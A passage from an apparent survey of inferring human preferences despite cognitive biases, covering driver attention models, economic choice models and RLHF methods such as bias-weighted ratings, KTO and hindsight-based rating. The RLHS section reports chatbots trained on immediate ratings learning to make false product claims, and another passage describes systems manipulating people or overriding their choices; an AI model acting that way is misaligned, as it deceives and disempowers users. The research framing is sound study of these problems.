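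Yet this learner was the best at predicting behaviour. After the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of a rational person's actions. The learner with the rational starting point predicted 63.6%, and the exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although its inferred rewards were by far the best. A designer who chose between these learners by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with nearly useless rewards. Many squares have several equally good actions, which lowers every learner's accuracy.

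A real person could never supply 8,000 complete policies, and people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend a middle ground between learning the planner freely and relying on what psychologists already know about biases.

### Estimating what a driver overlooks

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* takes such a middle course by having designers specify the form of the bias and the learner estimate its strength. The bias concerns attention. A driver cannot think about every object on the road, so she plans with a simplified picture that leaves some out. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look for ice, while one from southern California may tend to overlook it.

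In the model, the driver chooses a set C of objects before the trip and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of each set is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − n(C) + Σ bᵢnᵢ(C)).

V(C) is the average reward that the resulting plan would actually earn. n(C) is the number of objects in the set and represents mental effort. For each kind of object i, such as ice, nᵢ(C) is the number in the set and bᵢ is the driver's bias. A positive bᵢ makes her more likely to notice these objects, and a negative one makes her less likely to.

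The learner is given the driver's route but not the set of objects she considered. For each possible set, it multiplies the probability that she chose that set by the probability that a driver considering it would take the observed route. It then adds up these products and searches for the biases that maximize the total.

The researchers first tested this in a simple driving game. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. Ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50 for each kind of object, and gave the learner 125 trips by each driver across 25 road layouts. The learner estimated the biases for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

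The difference follows from the formula. Suppose that overlooking a certain parked car would lead to a crash. The driver would lose 100 points for the crash and another 100 for not reaching the goal. Considering the car takes an effort of 1, so the log odds that she notices it are 200 − 1 + b. This is at least 149 for any bias in the range, so she always notices the car and her route does not depend on b. Overlooking a cone in her path loses her only 10 points. The log odds are then 9 + b, so she usually notices the cone if b is above −9 and overlooks it if b is below. A learner can therefore infer something about her bias for cones from her route. But a learner that has seen only roads where parked cars are dangerous could not predict how she would treat them where they matter less.

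The second test used ten traffic scenes that the self-driving company Waymo recorded on real roads. The biases concerned the position and movement of other vehicles, such as whether they were approaching. The researchers avoided solving a new planning problem for every set of objects by using a program that could already drive and hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. They simulated 215 drivers, and the learner reliably recovered each driver's biases from 80 nine-second trips, or 12 minutes of driving. Tests with between 1.5 and 75 minutes of data suggested that 12 minutes was about the least it needed.

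Only the surrounding traffic came from real people, because the recordings did not include the drivers' actions. The method has therefore not yet been shown to work on human behaviour. It also treats the reward function as known, so it avoids the ambiguity between planner and reward instead of resolving it. Finally, it assumes that the set of objects a driver takes into account stays fixed during a trip, whereas a real driver would react to a child running into the road.

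Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that infers both the reward and how much effort attention takes. It can infer both because it assumes that people divide their attention optimally, given that effort. This assumption rules out the kind of bias that makes the Californian driver overlook ice even when noticing it would be well worth the effort.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

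Economists face the same ambiguity in *dynamic discrete choice*, a field that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, often to predict the effects of a new policy such as a tax. In an August 2026 survey comparing this field with IRL, Rawat and Rust explain why researchers cannot infer both people's beliefs and their preferences from choices alone.

Suppose a person chooses among 3 actions in each of 10 states. The choice probabilities contain 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. There are 301 unknowns: 30 for the reward function, 270 for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and one for the discount factor. No amount of data can determine these unknowns from the 20 choice probabilities without further assumptions.

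Rawat and Rust set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability, which always fits perfectly. If a driver takes an exit 80% of the time, the reward is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for taking it and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for driving on. In their version of the noisily rational model with β = 1, these rewards reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, whatever she believes about the roads ahead. This is the counterpart, in the noisy model, of the tailored reward that made Ben rational.

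The usual remedy is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened and treat them as the person's beliefs. But this assumption rules out false beliefs. Rawat and Rust warn that newer methods make the same assumption, even when they learn directly from recorded events and never estimate the probabilities.

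If the rewards are known instead, the learner can infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and estimated what the server believed about how the direction of each serve affected the chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve less well than they could. Tennis is a plausible setting for this method because players clearly want to win, but the result still depends on the assumed reward. If a server also wanted to save energy for the next game, that preference could be mistaken for a false belief.

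Observing people in different environments can help to identify their rewards. Suppose a tourist always takes the coastal road to a fishing village. She may like the road or the village. If a landslide diverts the road to another town, she will keep taking it only if she likes the road. More generally, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward function up to a constant. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the theorem assumes that the planner is known. The conclusion about the tourist likewise assumes that she has heard about the landslide. If she hasn't, she may set off along the coast even though she cares only about the village.

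Researchers can also ask people what they expect, as Shaheen and colleagues did when their participants rated the elf's chance of slipping. These answers provide evidence about beliefs without relying on choices. But people may not act on the beliefs they report, especially when they have to decide quickly.

Once the beliefs and the discount factor are settled, the learner still has to set part of the reward function by assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that giving an outside option, such as not taking part, a reward of zero may be reasonable. Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of readers of serial fiction, assuming that a reader who stops gets no further reward. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the choices perfectly.

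Some predictions don't require the learner to resolve the ambiguity. Whether the tourist likes the road or the village, a toll on the road makes the trip less attractive by the same amount, so both explanations predict the same response. Their predictions differ only for the landslide. A designer can therefore check whether every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction in the case they care about.

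Rawat and Rust note that researchers have done little work on inferring the rewards of people who settle for a good-enough result, or on whether these people settle because they cannot find the best option or because they hold irrational beliefs. Rawat and Rust think perfect rationality is an implausible assumption now that a chess program can beat every human player.

### Is impatience an error or a preference?

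The walker in the restaurant experiment prefers the vegetarian meal from four steps away and the donut from one step away. Even if a learner had full information about her, including her discount curve and her beliefs, a machine helping her would still have to choose which preference to serve. Two descriptions fit every choice she makes. In the first, she values the meal at 30 and the donut at 20 but has an impatient planner, so the machine would steer her past the shop. In the second, she is rational and a donut is worth more to her when it is close, so the machine would let her go in.

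Observing more choices would not settle the matter. If she crossed the street to avoid the donut shop, this would confirm that she wanted the meal at that moment, but not that her wishes then should override her wishes at the shop door. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

Economists disagree about how to treat impatience. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as following a consistent plan to maximise their satisfaction over time. On this view, a smoker smokes because he judges the pleasure to be worth the later harm, and a machine that hid his cigarettes would make him worse off. This view resembles Paul Samuelson's *revealed preference* approach, which assumes rational behaviour and derives preferences from choices.

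In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin judged people's welfare by their long-run preferences, so they counted the extra weight a person gives to the present as a mistake. Evans and colleagues likewise treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias that a learner should separate from what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann accept revealed preference as an approximation but object to taking it too far, because people who fail to reach a goal do not necessarily want to fail.

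A similar dispute about risk goes back to the 1950s, when the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices:

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. Expected utility cannot explain this, because both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. Without it, the comparison is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, as in the second choice.

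Allais thought reasonable people could make both choices, because certainty has a value of its own. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had helped develop expected utility theory, at first made the same two choices, but after thinking about them he decided he had made an error and changed one. A machine should respect a person's willingness to pay for certainty if Allais was right, but help her correct the inconsistency if Savage was.

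Asking people what they think on reflection may not settle such cases, because their answers can depend on which arguments they have heard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974) in which participants disagreed about which answer to Allais's problem was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values.

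Some disagreements about a bias are about facts, and evidence can resolve those. If a cautious driver still keeps a large gap after she has learned and accepted how often the car ahead brakes, a false belief about its braking no longer explains her caution. A designer might then decide to respect whatever people choose when they are well informed. That seems a sensible rule for risk, but it is a normative assumption, and it doesn't help much in the case of the walker, who already knows what is in the donut.

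A system can cause harm by treating too much behaviour as preference or too much as error. In the first case, it can create the evidence for its own conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. In the second case, if the system has a confident estimate of someone's preferences and predicts that she will choose badly, it can calculate that she would be better off if it chose for her or changed how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that their framework does not represent her interest in making her own decisions.

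A designer could limit corrections to those the person has asked for. For example, a navigation program could avoid donut shops because the walker told it to before she set out. This keeps the machine from imposing its own standard of rationality on her. But if she later asks for directions to the nearest donut shop, the program has to determine whether her earlier instruction still applies.

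## Biased human ratings in the training of language models

Nobody can write down a reward function for good chatbot answers, so developers learn one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that explains these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

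The reward model relies on the noisily rational formula for two options, with the scores r as the rewards:

P(A over B) = logistic(β [r(A) − r(B)]), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Developers usually give β the same value for every rater and every question, so a rater's bias enters the reward just as it did in the two-option example. If three out of four choices favour a tempting but wrong answer, the formula with β = 1 gives the sound answer a reward that is lower by ln 3, or about 1.10. Training can then make the error worse, because a chatbot that maximises its score may almost never give the sound answer, even though raters chose it a quarter of the time.

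### A separate β for each choice

A well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman describes Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

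Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for choices that look like this kind of mistake. A language model acts as a detector. It reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

β = logistic(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.

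Suppose k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and four people answer the Linda problem. Three pick the feminist bank teller, and the detector gives each of these choices a D of 0.8. One picks the bank teller and gets a D of 0.2. The values of β are then about 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the sound one. The learner looks for the advantage x of the sound answer that makes all four choices most likely, so it maximises

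ln logistic(0.95x) + 3 ln logistic(−0.05x).

The best value is about +2.6, so the learner now rates the sound answer higher. With these values of β, one sound choice affects the sign of x as much as 20 biased ones.

D describes the choice rather than the question. Someone with statistical training who picks the bank teller has avoided a mistake most people make, so her choice keeps a high β. A method that lowered β for every choice on a tricky question would discard the evidence her choice provides.

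### Training on mostly biased labels

Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions that researchers had designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions on 8 biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has 30,000 cases on 30 biases, but they left out stereotyping because they consider it a social bias. They reduced each question to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one.

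The researchers simulated human raters by giving each question three labels in favour of the biased answer and one in favour of the sound answer. They also varied this ratio from 1:1 to 5:1. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small open language model, gave the sound answer on the larger set after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased to sound labels | β = 1 throughout | β set by the detector |
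|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the column for β = 1, training amplifies the bias. At 3:1, a quarter of the labels favoured the sound answer, but the trained model gave it less than 2% of the time. Other fixed values of β, from 0.1 to 0.9, did no better, and neither did random ones.

With β set by the detector, the model did better than its untrained version at every ratio. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed β. That was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the difference was not significant with only 21 test questions.

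Horter and colleagues checked general performance with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The score fell by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 0. The small drop is reassuring, but one test provides little evidence about the model's other abilities.

Most of the improvement came from the detector. At 3:1, every question had the same mix of labels, so the labels alone always favoured the biased answer. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by more than 80 points over training with β = 1. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. The detector was so consistently wrong on some biases that the researchers reversed its scores, using 20 examples with known answers for each bias. Training a reward model on the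 detector's outputs alone would show whether the human labels add anything.

To test how much error the method tolerates, the researchers also added random noise to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They calculated that the changes to β would still do more good than harm. But this test doesn't cover systematic errors, which a detector could also make. Language models pick up human biases from their training data, so a detector may miss the mistakes that raters make most often.

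### When the detector cannot tell the choices apart

If the detector flags the Linda problem as a trap but gives all four choices the same D, every choice has the same β, and the learner infers an advantage of −1.10/β for the sound answer. The sign is wrong whatever D is. A D of 0.8 even makes the error larger, with an inferred advantage of about −23, because only a huge difference in reward could explain why three out of four such unreliable raters agreed. Training would probably stop before the scores moved that far apart, but they would still move in the wrong direction.

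Horter and colleagues saw this failure in an experiment on the smaller set. When both choices on a question shared their average D, the trained model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with β = 1 (9.9%). When each choice had its own D, that rose to 54.6%.

The method discounts biased choices but does not model the direction of the bias. Suppose a learner were given the fact that the description of Linda adds 2 to the appeal of the wrong answer. It could then calculate the sound answer's advantage A from the three-to-one split by solving A − 2 = −1.10, which gives A = 0.90. This learner would not need a detector to separate the choices, but it would need the size of the bias. The method with a varying β does not need the size of the bias, but it does need some raters to choose soundly, because otherwise there are no sound choices for it to favour.

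Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism, but they defend doing so in situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. The Linda problem is an easy case because it has a logically correct answer. There is no such standard for judging whether a reply is tactful, so a detector could misclassify a rater's unusual taste as a bias.

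### Prospect theory as a training objective

An earlier method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, changed the training objective instead of β. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *KTO* and modeled the objective on the shape of prospect theory's value curve. Raters only mark single answers as good or bad, so the method needs no pairs of answers. It also needs no separate reward model.

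For each answer, the method calculates

r = ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model).

If training doubles an answer's probability, r is 0.69. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers that the trained model tends to give. The objective is to maximise the average of

v = λ_G × logistic(c(r − z)) for good answers, and v = λ_B × logistic(c(z − r)) for bad ones.

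The constant c sets how quickly the curve flattens. With c = 0.1, raising r − z from 10 to 20 increases the value of a good answer by 0.15, but a further rise to 30 adds only 0.07. Setting λ_B above λ_G would represent loss aversion by giving bad answers more weight than good ones.

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or outperformed direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs. In one comparison on mathematical word problems, it scored 53.5% against 40.0%. But loss aversion explains little of these results. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights for good and bad answers to 1 by default, and found that the method usually works best when good answers carry as much total weight as bad ones, or up to 50% more. When they gave good answers half the weight of bad ones, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to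 30.5%. They suggest that avoiding bad answers might deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic language, so the best weights depend on the task rather than on how loss-averse the raters are.

The method also does not try to work out what raters would want without their biases. Its value curve applies to changes in an answer's probability, whereas the learners in earlier sections applied such curves to what a person gains or loses. A theorem in the same paper shows that when raters disagree about two answers and both weights are equal, each update makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the other. This helps if the minority's ratings are noise, but not in the Linda example, where the majority is wrong.

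Developers have continued to use this approach in training. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, draws on it to train reasoning models to give more factual answers.

### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

Raters can also be wrong because they judge advice before they know its consequences. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Until her television arrives, she will be happier with a chatbot that falsely claims it has 8K than with one that admits the shop has no such set. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, RLHF rewards the false claim.

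In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters judge a chatbot only after seeing a simulated outcome. For example, after a customer decides which television to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees this before judging the chatbot. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic, because its claims do not change whether the television has 8K.

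The researchers trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. Another language model acted as the rater. When it gave its ratings immediately, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the true usefulness of the advice fell.

They then tested two versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people, who each received a requirement such as 8K resolution. A purchase scored −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

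| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

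This is good evidence that hindsight helps with false beliefs about the outcome. The rater no longer has to predict anything, so the learner needs no model of how she predicts. But the test was favourable, because a product either met the requirement or did not. The effects of choosing a university course may take years to appear, and a simulation of them could easily be wrong. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also leaves other biases in place, such as when a rater who sees the outcome still weighs a small loss too heavily.

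### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can also ask the raters to adapt, instead of adapting the training to them as all these methods do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short clips of a delivery van in a grid world. The van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

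Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, and in another, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none. Most RLHF methods assume that people compare the total points earned within each clip, called the *partial return*. The detour has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. But a person may instead judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play. The direct route keeps the best achievable total at 45, while the detour reduces it to 41.

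With β = 1, a person who judges by this shortfall prefers the direct route 98% of the time. A learner that assumes she compares partial returns can fit this preference only by inferring that each coin loses her 2 points, when it earns her 1. The learner's model is misspecified, even though neither way of judging is irrational.

The researchers first taught participants how the points worked, so the true rewards were known. They then trained ten people to compare partial returns and ten to compare shortfalls, with another ten as a control group. Each person judged 50 pairs of clips. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better. The rewards inferred from people trained on shortfalls also led to near-optimal driving more often than those inferred from the control group. The rewards inferred from people trained on partial returns performed comparatively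 poorly, even though those people's choices fit the intended model better.

In a further experiment, participants learned a comparison method in the delivery game and then tried to apply it to a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on partial returns carried over to the new game, but training on shortfalls did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired from learning both a demanding calculation and a new game. The failure to carry over is a serious limitation because, in practice, developers would have to train people on tasks with known rewards and then ask them about tasks with unknown rewards.

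The researchers also tried changing only the question they asked about each pair. This takes much less effort than training, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

The experiments did not try to remove risk aversion or other biases, although the researchers think similar training might help with those too. They also note that their models differ mainly when people judge sequences of decisions. Most chatbot ratings concern a single answer, where the differences largely disappear.

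### What language models assume about people

Language models did part of the judging in both the bias-detection and hindsight studies, so their assumptions about people matter. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted almost 10,000 choices that people had made between gambles.

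When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and a moderate correlation of 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

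The researchers also tested whether the models could infer preferences from choices, which is the task of IRL. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets for it, for example, is stronger evidence than giving up one. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, which closely matched that of a Bayesian learner that assumes noisy rationality.

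People therefore seem to make the same assumption as the models, at least when they see no sign of a bias. In the restaurant experiment, by contrast, the walker's route gave participants a reason to think of temptation. Because people often share the assumption, it is hard to notice when a language model treats them as too rational. A developer who checks the model's inferences against human judgement may find that the two agree closely even if both have misread the person. Comparing the model's predictions with real choices, as in the gambling test, is more likely to reveal the error.

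The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. Later studies of a related question, how models make their own choices, have had mixed results. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' choices generally follow expected utility. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

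In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat.

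People's choices shift in the same direction. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that this happens because people buying a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price. They measured both effects in ten of the models by varying prices and quality slightly, and found the two together in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. A model that chooses as people do in one situation may therefore choose differently from them when prices change, so developers who use it in place of human raters would need to test it on the kind of choice they care about.
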